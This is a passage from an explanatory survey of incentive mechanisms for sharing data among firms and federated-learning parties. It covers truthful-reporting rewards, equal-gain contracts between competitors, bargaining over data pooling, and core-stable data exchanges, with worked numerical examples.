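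Under Witt and colleagues' own rule, a party earns a point only when its answer is identical to a peer's on the same question, and loses one when their answers to two different questions match. Giving the same answer every time therefore earns nothing. They prove that honesty is best for questions with two equally common answers and equally likely errors in both directions, as long as fewer than half of the parties deviate. The limit matters because if a majority reverses its answers, a reversed answer is more likely to match a peer's than an honest one.

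### Honest parties with unusual data

A hospital with unusual patients can look like it is cheating. Its honest updates are far from the average, and under the payment scheme proposed by Dorner and colleagues, it pays for the difference. They warn that such parties may choose not to take part, even though data from underrepresented groups can be crucial to a model that has to work for everyone.

An unusual party may also have a reason to distort its updates. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows this with four parties that care only about their own accuracy. They train a model with one adjustable number, and their ideal values for it are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5. Honest training settles on 1.25. If the first party triples its updates, training settles on 0.94, closer to its ideal of 0. Its loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88,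 while the loss of the party that wanted 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

Their remedy charges parties for the size of their updates instead of the distance from the average:

C · (squared size of party i's update − average squared size of the others' updates)

A hospital with unusual patients pays nothing extra if its updates are no larger than anyone else's. In tests on FeMNIST, Twitter messages and text by Shakespeare, the payment scheme removed the benefit of exaggeration for one party when the other two were honest, although exaggeration had little benefit on the Twitter data even without the scheme.

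The rule gives up some protection in return. A saboteur could send an update of normal size that points in the wrong direction and pay nothing extra. A free rider that sends an empty update would receive money, because its update is smaller than the others'. Chakarov and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that parties never shrink their updates. A consortium therefore has to decide whether sabotage or losing members with rare data is the greater risk.

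Peer comparison is least useful when only one party holds a certain kind of data. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that when there are no other contributors to compare a party with, it can earn as much from invented measurements as from real ones, so it collects no data. In their 2024 paper, Clinton and colleagues have additional parties collect scarce data, even if their costs are higher, so that the server can compare submissions. In the worst case, the total penalty rises by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of parties, and they prove that no mechanism can avoid this.

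The server need not rely on peers being honest if it has genuine test data that none of the parties has seen. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* values a dataset by how much more probable the hidden test data becomes once a model has learned from that dataset. If a party's reward depends only on its own dataset and the hidden data, honesty is its best choice whatever the others submit. With Shapley values, which also take the others' data into account, honesty is again best only if the others are honest. The proof that honesty is best also fails if the server scales all rewards to the largest contributor's, as Sim and colleagues' model-grading scheme does.

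This method can accommodate unusual data. A party can tell the server in advance that its measurements are noisier than the others', or that its house prices are higher by a fixed amount, and the server adjusts the model accordingly. In experiments with three parties, one party tried withholding half its data, submitting three copies of its data, corrupting its inputs or outputs, and adding fake data with wrong labels. Honest submission earned the highest value on average. But when the researchers added a lot of noise to the hidden test data, withholding or corrupting data sometimes scored better. The server therefore needs its own clean test data, which for rare diseases may be as hard to obtain as the data the parties are supposed to share.

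## Equal gains for firms in the same market

Even if all the data in an exchange is genuine, a developer may lose customers to a rival it has helped. Accuracy shaping, one-for-one exchange and model grading do not account for this risk. Other researchers also model the market in which the firms compete, so each firm's profit depends partly on how good its rivals are.

### Competition on quantity or price

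Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, describe taxi companies that use records of past trips to schedule their drivers. Better schedules lower the cost of each kilometre driven. With n records, this cost is

c(n) = c₀ + b/n^β

where c₀ is the cost with a perfect model, b determines how much data can save, and β, which is at most 1, is smaller for harder tasks. On a hard task, costs fall slowly as data grows, so even a company with many records still has something to gain from more.

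With two companies, the price that company i can charge depends on how many kilometres both offer:

p_i = 1 − q_i − γq_j

Here q_i and q_j are the two companies' quantities, and γ measures how similar their services are. If γ is close to 1, passengers hardly care which company they use. If it is 0, the companies do not compete, and if it is negative, each company's service makes the other's more attractive. The companies may choose quantities and let the market set the price (Cournot competition) or set prices themselves (Bertrand competition), which usually makes competition fiercer.

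Suppose the companies can either pool all their records or share nothing. When they compete on quantity, Tsoy and Konstantinov's condition for a company to gain from pooling amounts to

2 × (fall in its own cost) > γ × (fall in its rival's cost)

When the companies compete on price, 2 − γ² replaces the 2, so the condition is harder to meet. If γ is zero or negative, both companies always gain.

Suppose one company has 300 records and the other has 100. On an easy task with β = 1, pooling lowers the smaller company's cost by nine times as much as the larger one's. Under quantity competition, the larger company therefore agrees only if γ is below 0.22. On a harder task with β = 0.5, the smaller company's cost falls only 6.5 times as much, and the limit rises to 0.31. Less similar services and harder tasks thus both favour sharing, and the smaller company gains in every case.

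In general, a company agrees to pool only if its rival holds a large enough share of the combined data. On an easy task with quantity competition, the minimum share is a third for γ = 0.5 and rises to 41% as γ approaches 1. With price competition it approaches 50%, so a company with more data than its rival will refuse to pool when their services are almost identical.

The result also depends on how customers spend their money. In an appendix, Tsoy and Konstantinov consider passengers who spend a fixed share of their income on taxis and don't care which company they use. Lower costs then bring no extra revenue into the market, and each company's profit depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Pooling makes the costs equal, so it always reduces the profit of the company with more data.

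A company's refusal to pool data can harm the public. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that under quantity competition, pooling raises the sum of profits and passengers' benefits if the companies' costs differed by at most γ/6 beforehand, on a scale where 1 is the most anyone would pay for a kilometre. With 300 and 100 records and γ = 0.6, the difference in costs is well within this limit, yet the larger company refuses.

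The companies can often still agree on a partial exchange. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the companies choose the exchange that maximises the product of their gains, a standard bargaining model devised by the mathematician John Nash. The smaller company then hands over all its records and the larger one only some. In the example with β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the larger company would refuse to pool, but it would give about 22 of its 300 records for all 100 of its rival's. The smaller company's profit then rises about four times as much as the larger one's. These figures are approximations that hold when data has only a small effect on costs.

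### Competition on the quality of models

Some firms hardly compete on price. Search engines are usually free to use, and a hotel booking site may not control the prices of the hotels it recommends. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* therefore models firms that win customers through better predictions.

A new customer first chooses a firm and then decides whether to accept its offer. The probability of acceptance is the firm's precision, P(N), which rises with the number N of data points the firm holds. Firms with the same amount of data have the same precision. Customers are more likely to choose a firm with higher precision, so firm i's market share is

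m_i = P(N_i)^r / (P₀ + Σ P(N_j)^r), summed over all firms j in the exchange

where r measures how strongly customers respond to differences in precision, and P₀ is the appeal of firms outside the exchange. The firm's profit is its probability of making a sale:

u_i = m_i · P(N_i)

A firm with more data attracts more customers and sells to a larger proportion of them. A rival's data hurts the firm only by reducing its market share.

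Suppose that P(N) = N/(N + 100), r = 1, there are no outside firms, and two firms hold 300 and 100 points. Their precisions are 0.75 and 0.5, so they attract 60% and 40% of customers and earn 0.45 and 0.20. If they pool everything, both reach a precision of 0.8 and split the customers evenly. Each earns 0.40, which doubles the smaller firm's profit but reduces the larger firm's, so the larger firm refuses to pool.

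One-for-one exchange does not solve the problem. The firms would swap 100 points each, leaving the larger firm with all 400 and the smaller with 200. The larger firm would then have a precision of 0.8, but its profit would fall to 0.436 because its rival had improved by more.

### Keeping market shares fixed

The researchers prove that a contract is Pareto-optimal exactly when at least one firm ends up with all the data. If no firm has all the data, the server can raise every firm's precision by the same percentage until one does. This keeps the firms' relative market shares the same and increases every firm's sales. Once a firm has all the data, no change can help one firm without hurting another. A firm that receives nothing extra loses customers when its rivals improve, so a change that helps some firms and hurts none would have to give every firm more data, which is impossible when one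 already has it all.

Many contracts are Pareto-optimal, including some that a sensible firm would refuse to sign. Pooling everything is one example. Another is giving the larger firm all 400 points and the smaller firm nothing, which would cut the smaller firm's profit to 0.192.

The researchers choose the Pareto-optimal contract that raises every firm's profit by the same percentage. The firm with the most data receives everything. Each other firm receives enough to raise its precision by the same percentage as the largest firm's:

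P(N_i) = P(n_i) · P(n_all) / P(n_top)

Here n_i is the number of points that firm i had at the start, n_top is the largest starting amount and n_all is the total. In the example, the larger firm receives all 100 of its rival's points, and its precision rises by 6.7%, from 0.75 to 0.8. The smaller firm's precision must therefore rise by the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.533, which requires about 14 extra points. The firms still attract 60% and 40% of customers, and both profits rise by 6.7%, to 0.480 and 0.213.

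The formula does not include r or P₀, so the firms do not have to agree on how sensitive customers are or how strong outside competitors are. All the firms gain more if they can take customers from outsiders. With P₀ = 0.5 in the example, both profits would rise by 8.6% instead of 6.7%.

If the firms start with equal amounts of data, the contract gives all the data to every firm. Two firms with 200 data points each would both reach 400, and their profits would rise by 20%.

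### Whether equal percentages are fair

The researchers argue that a firm contributing a lot of data may be unwilling to take part if its competitors double their sales while its own rise by only 10%. But the smaller firm also has reason to complain, because it contributes 100 data points and receives only 14 in return. The larger firm's profit rises by 0.030 and the smaller firm's by only 0.013, although neither could gain anything without the other.

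The smaller firm could receive much more without making the larger one worse off than before. The following contracts all give the larger firm the full 400 points:

| Rule for the smaller firm | Points it receives | Profit of larger firm | Profit of smaller firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage gains | 14 | 0.480 | 0.213 |
| Equal absolute gains | 22 | 0.474 | 0.224 |
| Largest product of gains | 31 | 0.468 | 0.235 |
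| Most the larger firm would accept | 65 | 0.450 | 0.272 |

Equal absolute gains match Filter and colleagues' standard of mutual fairness. Tsoy and Konstantinov expect two firms to reach the bargain that maximizes the product of their gains. Both rules are better for the smaller firm than equal percentages, so equal percentages seem fair mainly from the larger firm's point of view.

However, the equal-percentage rule has practical advantages. The other rules in the table require the firms to agree on r and P₀, and nobody has shown that these rules keep firms from understating their data.

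Customers would prefer full pooling to any of these contracts. In the example, 65% of customers accept an offer if the firms share nothing, 69% under the equal-gain contract and 80% under full pooling. No contract in the model reaches 80% and satisfies the larger firm, because the firms cannot pay each other. If they could, the smaller firm could compensate the larger one, since pooling raises the smaller firm's profit by 0.20 and lowers the larger firm's by only 0.05.

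### Declaring too little or too much

A firm can hide some of its data from its rivals and still train on it. Under the equal-gain contract, this provably never benefits the firm if precision is concave, meaning that each extra data point adds less precision than the one before. The contract is then strategyproof against this kind of lie.

Suppose the smaller firm declares only 50 of its 100 points. The larger firm then receives 50 points instead of 100, as the smaller firm hoped. But the contract now treats the smaller firm as much weaker than it is, and gives it only about 3 points instead of 14. Its profit falls from 0.213 to 0.200, almost exactly what it would earn without sharing.

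The larger firm has a different reason to be honest. If it declares only 200 of its 300 points, it still receives all 100 of its rival's, but those points appear to improve its precision by 12.5% instead of 6.7%, because extra data helps more when a firm has less of it. To match that percentage, the server gives the smaller firm about 29 points instead of 14, which lowers the larger firm's profit from 0.480 to 0.470.

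The contract does not prevent firms from declaring more data than they have. The researchers point out that firms have to send the points they declare, but a firm can fabricate the extra points. If the smaller firm adds 100 invented points to its 100 real ones, it receives about 86 points instead of 14. Even if the fake points do not harm the larger firm's model, the smaller firm's profit rises to 0.291 and the larger firm's falls to 0.441, less than it would earn alone. The server would therefore need a reliable test for fake points, including those meant to sabotage a rival's model.

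### A test with hotel bookings

To estimate realistic gains, the researchers used data from Expedia, a hotel booking website. Expedia had sorted the hotels into 100 groups by features such as price and star rating. The researchers used about 41,000 bookings to train models to predict which group a customer had booked from, and counted a prediction as correct if the right group was among the model's top one, three or five guesses. They averaged the precision of 20 models at each of 20 dataset sizes to get a curve of precision against dataset size.

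They then divided 20,000 data points among two to ten imaginary firms. Each firm had 60%, 75% or 90% as much data as the next larger one. Calculated profits under the equal-gain contract were 8% to 68% higher than without sharing. The gain was smallest for two firms of very unequal size on the easiest task, where the model had five guesses. It was largest for many firms of similar size when the model had only one guess.

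Gains also rose with the number of firms, but the researchers attribute this to the design of the experiment. The total was always 20,000 data points, so each firm started with less data when there were more firms. The larger of two unequal firms began with 12,500 points, and the largest of ten similar ones with about 3,100. The result does not mean that a newcomer with no data would make the exchange more valuable.

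The precision curves were not perfectly concave, so the proof that firms should declare all their data did not strictly apply. In a search for profitable lies, a firm acting alone could raise its profit by at most 0.038%. When two firms understated their data together, one of them could gain up to 1.42%. Gains this small would hardly justify the risk of being caught. Both figures come from cases with ten firms of very unequal size.

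These profits are calculated from the formula, not observed from customers' behavior. The data shows how precision grows with the number of bookings, but not how many customers, if any, leave a site with worse recommendations. How much a firm loses by helping a rival depends on that number, so the experiment does not test the model's main assumption.

### What the contract leaves out

Like one-for-one exchange, the contract gives a firm no extra credit for rare or especially useful data. The server also needs the precision curve before it can divide the data, and finding that curve requires training many models of different sizes. This is practical for the small models in the Expedia experiment but not for very large ones.

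The guarantee against understating data also does not cover firms whose precision is not concave, such as the driverless-car company whose data is worth little until its system can meet safety regulations.

Finally, the contract keeps relative market shares fixed only at the moment of the exchange. In the example, the gap between the two firms' precisions widens slightly, from 0.25 to 0.267. The larger firm also keeps a permanent copy of everything its rival knows. If customers who arrive later respond more strongly to quality, or if the larger firm uses its lead to collect data faster, the smaller firm could lose market share it would have kept without the exchange. The researchers did not study these later effects.

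When a market has more than two firms, some may also prefer to share only with each other and exclude a rival. In simulations of such markets, Tsoy and Konstantinov found that firms formed smaller sharing groups when their products were more alike or the task was easier.

### Sharing models or predictions instead of data

A firm that does not want to hand over its data could share its model or individual predictions. *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference* (Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2024) compares these options for two lenders that predict whether applicants will repay a loan. If both offer an applicant a loan, they split the expected profit or loss. The lenders can share their trained models, their predictions for each new applicant, both or neither.

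If a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, and one lender's model is more accurate, the lenders share nothing. If they shared predictions, both would follow the more accurate model. Their total profit would not change, but the lender with the less accurate model would now receive half of it, so the other lender would earn less. When the two models are equally accurate, neither lender has an advantage to lose, and sharing models and predictions is best for both.

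Sharing only the models can be best when the lenders do not know how often their models agree. If they compare the models and find that they make different mistakes, both lenders stay in the market and follow their own predictions. If they find that the models nearly always agree, the weaker lender does better by leaving. Both lenders benefit when it leaves, but applicants then have only one lender to choose from.

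Gafni and colleagues found it harder to construct a case where sharing only predictions is best. In their example, one firm can work out from its training data which of two rules is correct, while the other has better information about individual customers. In a simulation with real loan data, each of the other three options was best for some combination of costs and accuracies.

### Robots that learn at work

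In the models of taxi companies and recommendation sites, two firms with equal amounts of data always gain from pooling it, because neither gives up a lead. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) shows that even identical firms may refuse to share data. In its model, two firms use robots in warehouses or factories, and the robots produce both output and training data. If the firms pool their data, it makes both firms' robots more productive in the next period. Otherwise, each firm's data improves only its own robots.

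If the price of the output is fixed, pooling raises the firms' combined profit. But each firm initially deploys fewer robots than would be best for the two together, because it ignores how much its data helps the other. In a real market, however, more productive robots also increase output, which lowers the price for both firms. Tong and Manea prove that, if the number of robots is fixed, firms will pool their data only if the extra output raises the industry's total revenue. This happens when demand is elastic, meaning that a 1% fall in price increases sales by more than 1%.

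For example, two firms have ten robots each. Each robot produces 2 units if the firms learn separately and 3 if they pool their data, so pooling raises total output from 40 to 60. If the price is 120 minus total output, pooling lowers the price from 80 to 60 but raises combined revenue from 3,200 to 3,600, so the firms pool their data. In a smaller market, where the price is 90 minus total output, pooling would lower combined revenue from 2,000 to 1,800, so they keep their data separate. They do this because they fear producing too much, not because either fears falling behind the other.

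Tong and Manea also calculated results for markets in which firms choose how many robots to buy in both periods. Where demand was elastic, the gain from pooling was positive and rose slightly as more firms entered. Where the price fell quickly as output grew, pooling hurt firms regardless of how many there were. In this model, therefore, more competition does not always make sharing less attractive, contrary to common belief.

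Pooling may also change how many robots firms buy at the start. If learning continues at a steady pace, a firm's early robots become more valuable when the rival's data makes them more productive. If learning soon levels off, the rival's data may be nearly all the firm needs, so it has less reason to deploy robots early. This is a form of free riding, even though the firms pool all their data.

Tong and Manea conclude that governments should not require data sharing in every industry, and that it is least likely to be beneficial for necessities, for which demand is usually inelastic. This conclusion is doubtful because it is based on the firms' revenue and leaves out the effect on their customers. In the smaller market above, pooling costs the firms 200, but customers get 50% more output, at a price of 30 instead of 50. Their gain, usually measured as the increase in the difference between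 what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay, is 1,000. A legal requirement to share may do the most good in an industry whose firms refuse to share, provided that the firms still buy enough robots to learn from.

### Paying a rival to take data

Refusing to share protects a firm only if its rival cannot get similar data elsewhere. Taitler, Madmon and colleagues (2025), in *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor*, study a firm that publishes articles or videos and competes for users with a generative AI platform. The firm first decides what fraction α of its content to share. The platform then decides how much to buy from outside experts, who charge c per unit. If it buys an amount x, the fraction of users who stay with the firm is

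(1 − α)(1 − x)

In other words, users stay only if the platform has obtained what they want from neither source.

In the researchers' example, all the users together are worth 1 to either the firm or the platform, and expert data costs 0.32 per unit. If the firm shares nothing, the platform buys everything from experts and attracts all the users. The firm earns nothing and the platform earns 0.68. Both earn more if the firm instead shares 68% of its content and pays the platform 0.1 per unit to take it. The platform then buys nothing from experts and earns 0.748, while the firm keeps 32% of the users and earns 0.252 after the payment.

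This works because the experts' data overlaps with the firm's. Once the platform has 68% of the content, only 32% of what it buys from experts is new, so a unit that costs 0.32 brings in users worth only 0.32, and the platform has no reason to buy more. If the firm shared less, the platform would buy from the experts, and if the firm shared more, the firm would lose users unnecessarily.

In this basic version, the platform never benefits from paying for the firm's data. It can already attract all the users by buying from experts, and at a price of zero it earns 0.68 either way. Taitler and colleagues show in an appendix that a positive price can benefit both sides under other assumptions about overlap. They also assume the platform has to accept whatever the firm offers.

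The firm's strategy works only if the platform cannot tell the experts what to produce. A platform that could order only the missing 32% would pay only for new content. Each unit would then bring in users worth 1 at a cost of 0.32, so the platform would buy all of the missing content. The firm would have paid to give away most of its content without keeping any users.

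## Exchanges that no group wants to leave

When three or more parties exchange data, some of them may gain by leaving together and sharing only among themselves. A core-stable exchange, which no group would leave, is easy to find when sharing is free and harms nobody. It is harder to find when the parties also want a fair return for their data, and it may not exist when they compete.

### An exchange as a table

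*On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* (Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2024) describes an exchange as a table showing what fraction of its dataset each party gives to each of the others. The parties don't pay each other. Each has its own prediction task, so a dataset may be worth a lot to one party and little to another.

Take three hospitals whose datasets do not overlap. A's full dataset is worth 4 to B and 2 to C, B's is worth 2 to each of the others, and C's is worth 1 to each. Half a dataset is worth half as much. One possible exchange is:

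| Data from | Given to A | Given to B | Given to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 50%, worth 2 | 50%, worth 1 |
| B | 100%, worth 2 | – | 50%, worth 1 |
| C | 100%, worth 1 | 100%, worth 1 | – |

Each column adds up to what a hospital receives, and each row adds up to what it contributes. A and B each receive 3 and contribute 3, and C receives 2 and contributes 2.

Akrami and colleagues call an exchange reciprocal if each party benefits at least as much as it contributes to the others' benefit. Total benefits always equal total contributions, so one party can gain more than it contributes only if another gains less. In a reciprocal exchange, every party's benefit therefore equals its contribution. The researchers consider a lack of reciprocity a major obstacle to sharing, and mention hospitals that hold back data from clinical trials because they doubt they will get similar access in return.

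If datasets overlap, the server needs a rule for dividing credit for a party's benefit among those who supplied the data. The Shapley value is one such rule, but the theory allows any rule under which the credits add up to the benefit, a party that gives nothing earns nothing, and giving more never lowers a party's credit. Reciprocity rewards a hospital for scans that are especially useful to others, whereas one-for-one exchange balances the number of data points.

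### Fairness and stability together

Sharing nothing is reciprocal because everybody contributes and receives zero, but the hospitals would all gain by sharing something. If sharing is free and harms nobody, an exchange in which they share everything is core-stable, since no party could receive more elsewhere. However, it isn't reciprocal, because A would contribute 6 and receive 3, while C would contribute 2 and receive 4.

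Improving a reciprocal exchange for a group that wants to leave can make it no longer reciprocal for other participants. If B's and C's records are similar, giving A more of B's data lowers the credit that C earns from A, even though C has done nothing differently.

Akrami and colleagues nevertheless prove that an exchange with both properties always exists, as long as benefits and credits change continuously and more data never makes a party worse off. They do not need to assume that each additional data point is worth less than the one before, so the theorem covers a driverless-car company that gets little value from data until it has a lot. Classical theorems about markets for ordinary goods need stronger assumptions.

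The proof starts from a test for stability that uses a graph, with an arrow from one party to another whenever the first withholds some of its data from the second. If the arrows form no loop, the exchange is core-stable. In the hospital example, A withholds data from B and C, and B withholds data from C, so there is no loop. Any group that might leave therefore has a member that already receives everything from the group's other members. This member is A if A belongs to the group and B otherwise, and it cannot gain by leaving.

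The next step is to look for a reciprocal exchange among those without loops. For this, Akrami and colleagues replace each fraction x in the table with

z = −ln(1 − x)

which becomes very large as x approaches 1. They require the values of z around every possible loop to add up to at least some large number, so that in every loop at least one party gives almost all its data to the next. The permitted tables then form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted tables is also permitted.

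Akrami and colleagues then define an adjustment to the table. It reduces what a giver shares with a receiver if the giver's contributions minus benefits are greater than the receiver's, and increases it if they are smaller, as far as the loop condition allows. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous adjustment must leave at least one table unchanged. They show that such a table is reciprocal. It is also nearly core-stable, meaning that no group could leave and give every member more than a tiny gain. Repeating the argument with ever smaller gains leads, in the limit, to an exactly core-stable exchange.

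### What the theorem leaves open

A core-stable exchange can still leave useful data unshared, because a group leaves only if all its members gain. In the example, A could give its full dataset to B and C, and B could give its own to C. This would raise B's benefit from 3 to 5 and C's from 2 to 4 without making A worse off. There is a better exchange even among reciprocal ones. If A gives 75% of its data to B and none to C, and B gives all of its data to C, B's benefit rises to 4 and the others' benefits stay the same.

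The definition also assumes that a group loses everyone else's data when it leaves. This is true before the exchange begins, or if the parties continually supply new data through a server. But a hospital that has already copied another's files keeps them when it leaves.

Proving that an exchange exists does not give a fast way to find it. For data with diminishing returns, Akrami and colleagues give a method that repeatedly finds the parties that contribute more than they receive, then either reduces what they give or increases what they get. The method eventually reaches an exchange that is almost reciprocal and almost core-stable, but nobody has shown that it or any other method is always fast. The researchers also leave open how to search when datasets complement each other, as when one hospital holds patients' genetic data and another holds their treatment records.

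### Balance on average

Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar model in *Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing*. In it, a server randomly chooses whose datasets each party receives, and each party's contribution has to equal its benefit only on average. For example, if A's dataset is worth 4 to B and B's is worth 2 to A, A always receives B's data and B receives A's half the time. This suits parties that repeatedly trade new datasets, because imbalances even out over many trades.

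Bhaskara and colleagues' stability guarantee is weaker than Akrami and colleagues' in two ways. First, it covers only departing groups that also balance their members' contributions and benefits, whereas Akrami and colleagues' exchange withstands groups that make lopsided deals too. Second, Bhaskara and colleagues prove only that approximately stable exchanges exist.

They also show that stability can greatly reduce the total benefit. Suppose 103 parties form a ring in which each needs data from the next, and parties 1 and 103 have data worth 10 to each other. If the data goes round the ring, and party 103 receives party 1's valuable data only a tenth of the time, everyone gets an average benefit of 1, for a total of 103. But parties 1 and 103 can leave and get 10 each by trading only with each other, which breaks the ring. In any core-stable exchange, the total benefit is at most about 40,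 and each of the 101 other parties gets at most 0.2. In longer rings of this kind, the factor by which stability reduces the total benefit grows with the square root of the number of parties.

The server could toss a coin to choose between the exchange with the highest total benefit and a core-stable one. On average, this achieves at least half the highest total, and no group can more than double every member's benefit by leaving.

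Party 103 can also break the ring by hiding the data that party 102 needs. If the server never leaves a useful exchange unused, it must then pair party 103 with party 1, which raises party 103's benefit from 1 to 10. Bhaskara and colleagues give a rule under which no party gains by hiding data or tasks. The server finds the loop of parties that can give every member the largest equal benefit, carries out that exchange, removes those parties and repeats. In this example, the server would pair parties 1 and 103 first and leave the other 101 parties with nothing.

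### When sharing has a cost

Sharing everything is no longer automatically stable if it burdens the giver, for example with the work of preparing records or a risk to patients' privacy. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) subtracts this burden from each party's benefit. Even without a reciprocity requirement, a core-stable exchange may then not exist.

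In one example with three parties, a dataset is useful only if the recipient gets almost all of it, and no party is willing to share with both of the others. If nobody shares, two parties can gain by exchanging data. But whichever two do so, one of them would rather exchange with the third, which accepts because it has no partner. The parties could instead pass data around in a circle, but then one of them loses more by sharing than it gains from the new data, so it drops out.

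Song and colleagues prove that a core-stable exchange always exists if each further portion of data is worth no more to the recipient than the one before, and the giver loses at least as much by sharing it. When these conditions hold and each pair among three parties could give both its members a certain benefit, all three can get at least that benefit at the same time by carrying out half of each pair's exchange. The economist Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 that games in which such compromises are always possible have a core-stable outcome.

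If only one of the two conditions holds, there may be no stable exchange. This is a problem for the driverless-car company, whose data becomes more valuable as it accumulates. Akrami and colleagues' theorem covers this company's case when sharing is free, but Song and colleagues' theorem does not cover it when sharing is costly.

Finding a stable exchange can also be hard. Song and colleagues prove that, even if both conditions hold and only small groups can leave, the problem is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method. Without the conditions, even deciding whether a stable exchange exists is NP-hard. In simulations of parties that wanted to estimate averages, however, the number of steps their search method took grew only in proportion to the number of parties.

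### Rivals that shut each other out

In Song and colleagues' model, a party's cost depends only on what it shares. But a competing firm also loses customers when two rivals exchange data without it. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes each firm's market share depend on every firm's accuracy.

In the simplest version, all customers choose the most accurate firm, and firms that tie for first place split the market equally. Suppose three firms have equally useful datasets, and a firm's accuracy is the amount of data it receives from others. If all three share everything, each gets a third of the market. If firms 1 and 2 share only with each other, their accuracy is 1 and firm 3's is 0. Firms 1 and 2 then get half the market each instead of a third, so sharing everything is no longer stable.

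Excluding firm 3 is stable. Firm 3 could offer its data to firm 1, but firm 1 would gain only if it became more accurate than every other firm, and then firm 3 would still have no customers. If firms 1 and 3 tied as the most accurate, firm 1 would have half the market, as it already does.

Tang and colleagues prove that a core-stable exchange always exists in such a market if accuracy changes continuously with data and never falls as data is added. To construct one, they consider every group that can at least match the firms outside it, even if those firms share everything with each other. They then choose the group whose members would each get the largest market share, or the biggest of the tied groups if there are several.

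If the firms are identical, the winning group is a bare majority. Of ten firms, six would share data and each get a sixth of the market, while the other four would have no customers. The best available model would then use six datasets instead of ten. Stability in this sense protects the firms that share data, but not their customers or the excluded firms.

### Customers who respond gradually

Real customers may stay with a slightly less accurate firm because of its brand or because they like using it. Tang and colleagues model this with a market share much like the one in the equal-gain contract:

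u_i = g(P_i) / Σ g(P_j), summed over all firms j

where P_i is firm i's accuracy and g is a function that rises with accuracy and is zero at zero.

In the three-firm example, let g(P) = P, so that a firm's market share is proportional to its accuracy. Firms 1 and 2 again share with each other and have half the market each. Firm 3 now offers firm 1 all its data in exchange for 10% of firm 1's. If firm 1 accepts and stops sharing with firm 2, the three accuracies are 1, 0 and 0.1. Firm 1's market share rises from 50% to 91%, and firm 3's from zero to 9%. Firms 2 and 3 could then exchange all their data and get 50% each, which leaves firm 1 with nothing. Firm 1 can then make the same kind of offer as firm 3 did, so the process never settles.

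For identical firms, Tang and colleagues calculate how far the best possible exchange falls short of stability. If n firms share everything, each has 1/n of the market. If k of them leave, each leaver receives data from k − 1 others, and each firm left behind from n − k − 1. Every leaver's market share then grows by a factor of

n · g(k−1) / [(n−k) · g(n−k−1) + k · g(k−1)]

where the first term in the denominator is zero if k = n. The researchers take the value of k that makes this factor largest, and prove that no exchange withstands departures better than sharing everything. With three firms, two can leave and increase their shares by a factor of 1.5, whatever the function g. With very many firms and g(P) = P, the factor is about 1.21, for a group of around 71% of the firms. If market share depends on the square of accuracy, it is about 1.33.

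So far, a firm's own data have not counted toward its accuracy, so a firm left alone has an accuracy of zero and loses all its customers. There is still no core-stable exchange if each firm's own dataset counts as much as one it receives and market share remains proportional to accuracy. When two of three firms leave, the accuracies are then 2, 2 and 1, so each leaver has 40% of the market instead of a third. Leaving multiplies a firm's share by 1.2 rather than 1.5.

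The positive result, which assumes that customers always choose the most accurate firm, is more fragile than the negative result for gradual demand. The negative result holds for g(P) = P^r with any positive r, however large. In large markets, the factor rises with r, so leaving becomes more tempting as customers become more sensitive to accuracy. Stability returns only if a firm that is slightly less accurate than the best loses every customer. Few markets are likely to be that extreme, so the negative result is the better guide for most firms.

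### Sharing revenue within a group

Lopsided offers succeed because firm 1 can keep most of the gain. Tang and colleagues prove that a core-stable exchange exists again if every group that shares data also divides its revenue equally. Under this rule, firms 1 and 2 still have half the market each. If firm 3 offers firm 1 its data, the two can capture the whole market, but firm 1 must give half the revenue to firm 3, so it is no better off.

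To build the stable arrangement, Tang and colleagues first form the group with the highest revenue per member, then repeat this with the remaining firms until none is left. If any other group tried to form, whichever of its members the procedure had placed first would gain nothing by joining. That group was still possible when the member was placed, but the procedure put the member in one that paid at least as much.

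This remedy requires payments between firms, which most of the exchanges described so far avoid. It also gives a firm that contributes little the same income as one that contributes a lot, so it could bring back free riding in data collection. Rivals that pool their revenue also have much less reason to compete, so competition authorities might object.

### A simulated market for housing data

Tang and colleagues tested how easily firms could find a stable exchange when all customers choose the most accurate firm. They used California Housing, a dataset of 20,640 records with eight features, such as income, house age and location. They divided the features among three groups of four firms and gave each firm different records. Every firm wanted to predict house values, which required all three sets of features. The researchers estimated how useful each kind of data was to each firm and assumed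 that the scarcest kind limits a firm's accuracy.

Finding the best group exactly is hard in general, so the procedure takes a shortcut. It starts with all the firms, repeatedly removes the least accurate member, and checks whether the remaining group can still beat any group of outsiders. It returns the smallest group it finds that can. With 12 to 30 firms, this took less than 0.015 seconds.

With 12 firms, the shortcut found a core-stable exchange in all 30 tests based on the housing data, and in 89% of the 200 tests where the researchers drew the usefulness of each kind of data at random. In the other 11%, the theorem guarantees that a stable exchange existed, but the shortcut missed it. The tests therefore evaluate the search method and provide little evidence about whether real firms would stay together. The researchers calculated accuracy and market share from formulas and did not observe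 any customers.

### What the firms left behind might do

Whether a group gains by leaving depends on how the others respond. Tang and colleagues assume the worst case for the leavers, in which all the remaining firms share everything with each other. This assumption makes leaving less attractive, so more exchanges count as stable.

Suppose there are four identical firms and all customers choose the most accurate one. If three of them share with each other and exclude the fourth, each of the three gets a third of the market. If one then leaves to share with the excluded firm while the other two continue to share with each other, all four tie and each gets a quarter. Leaving would reduce the firm's market share, so the exchange is stable.

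If the firms left behind shared nothing, any two firms could leave and get half the market each. No exchange would be stable, because the two firms with the smallest market shares always have less than half each and would both gain by leaving. Dividing revenue equally would not help, since those two could still leave and earn half each.

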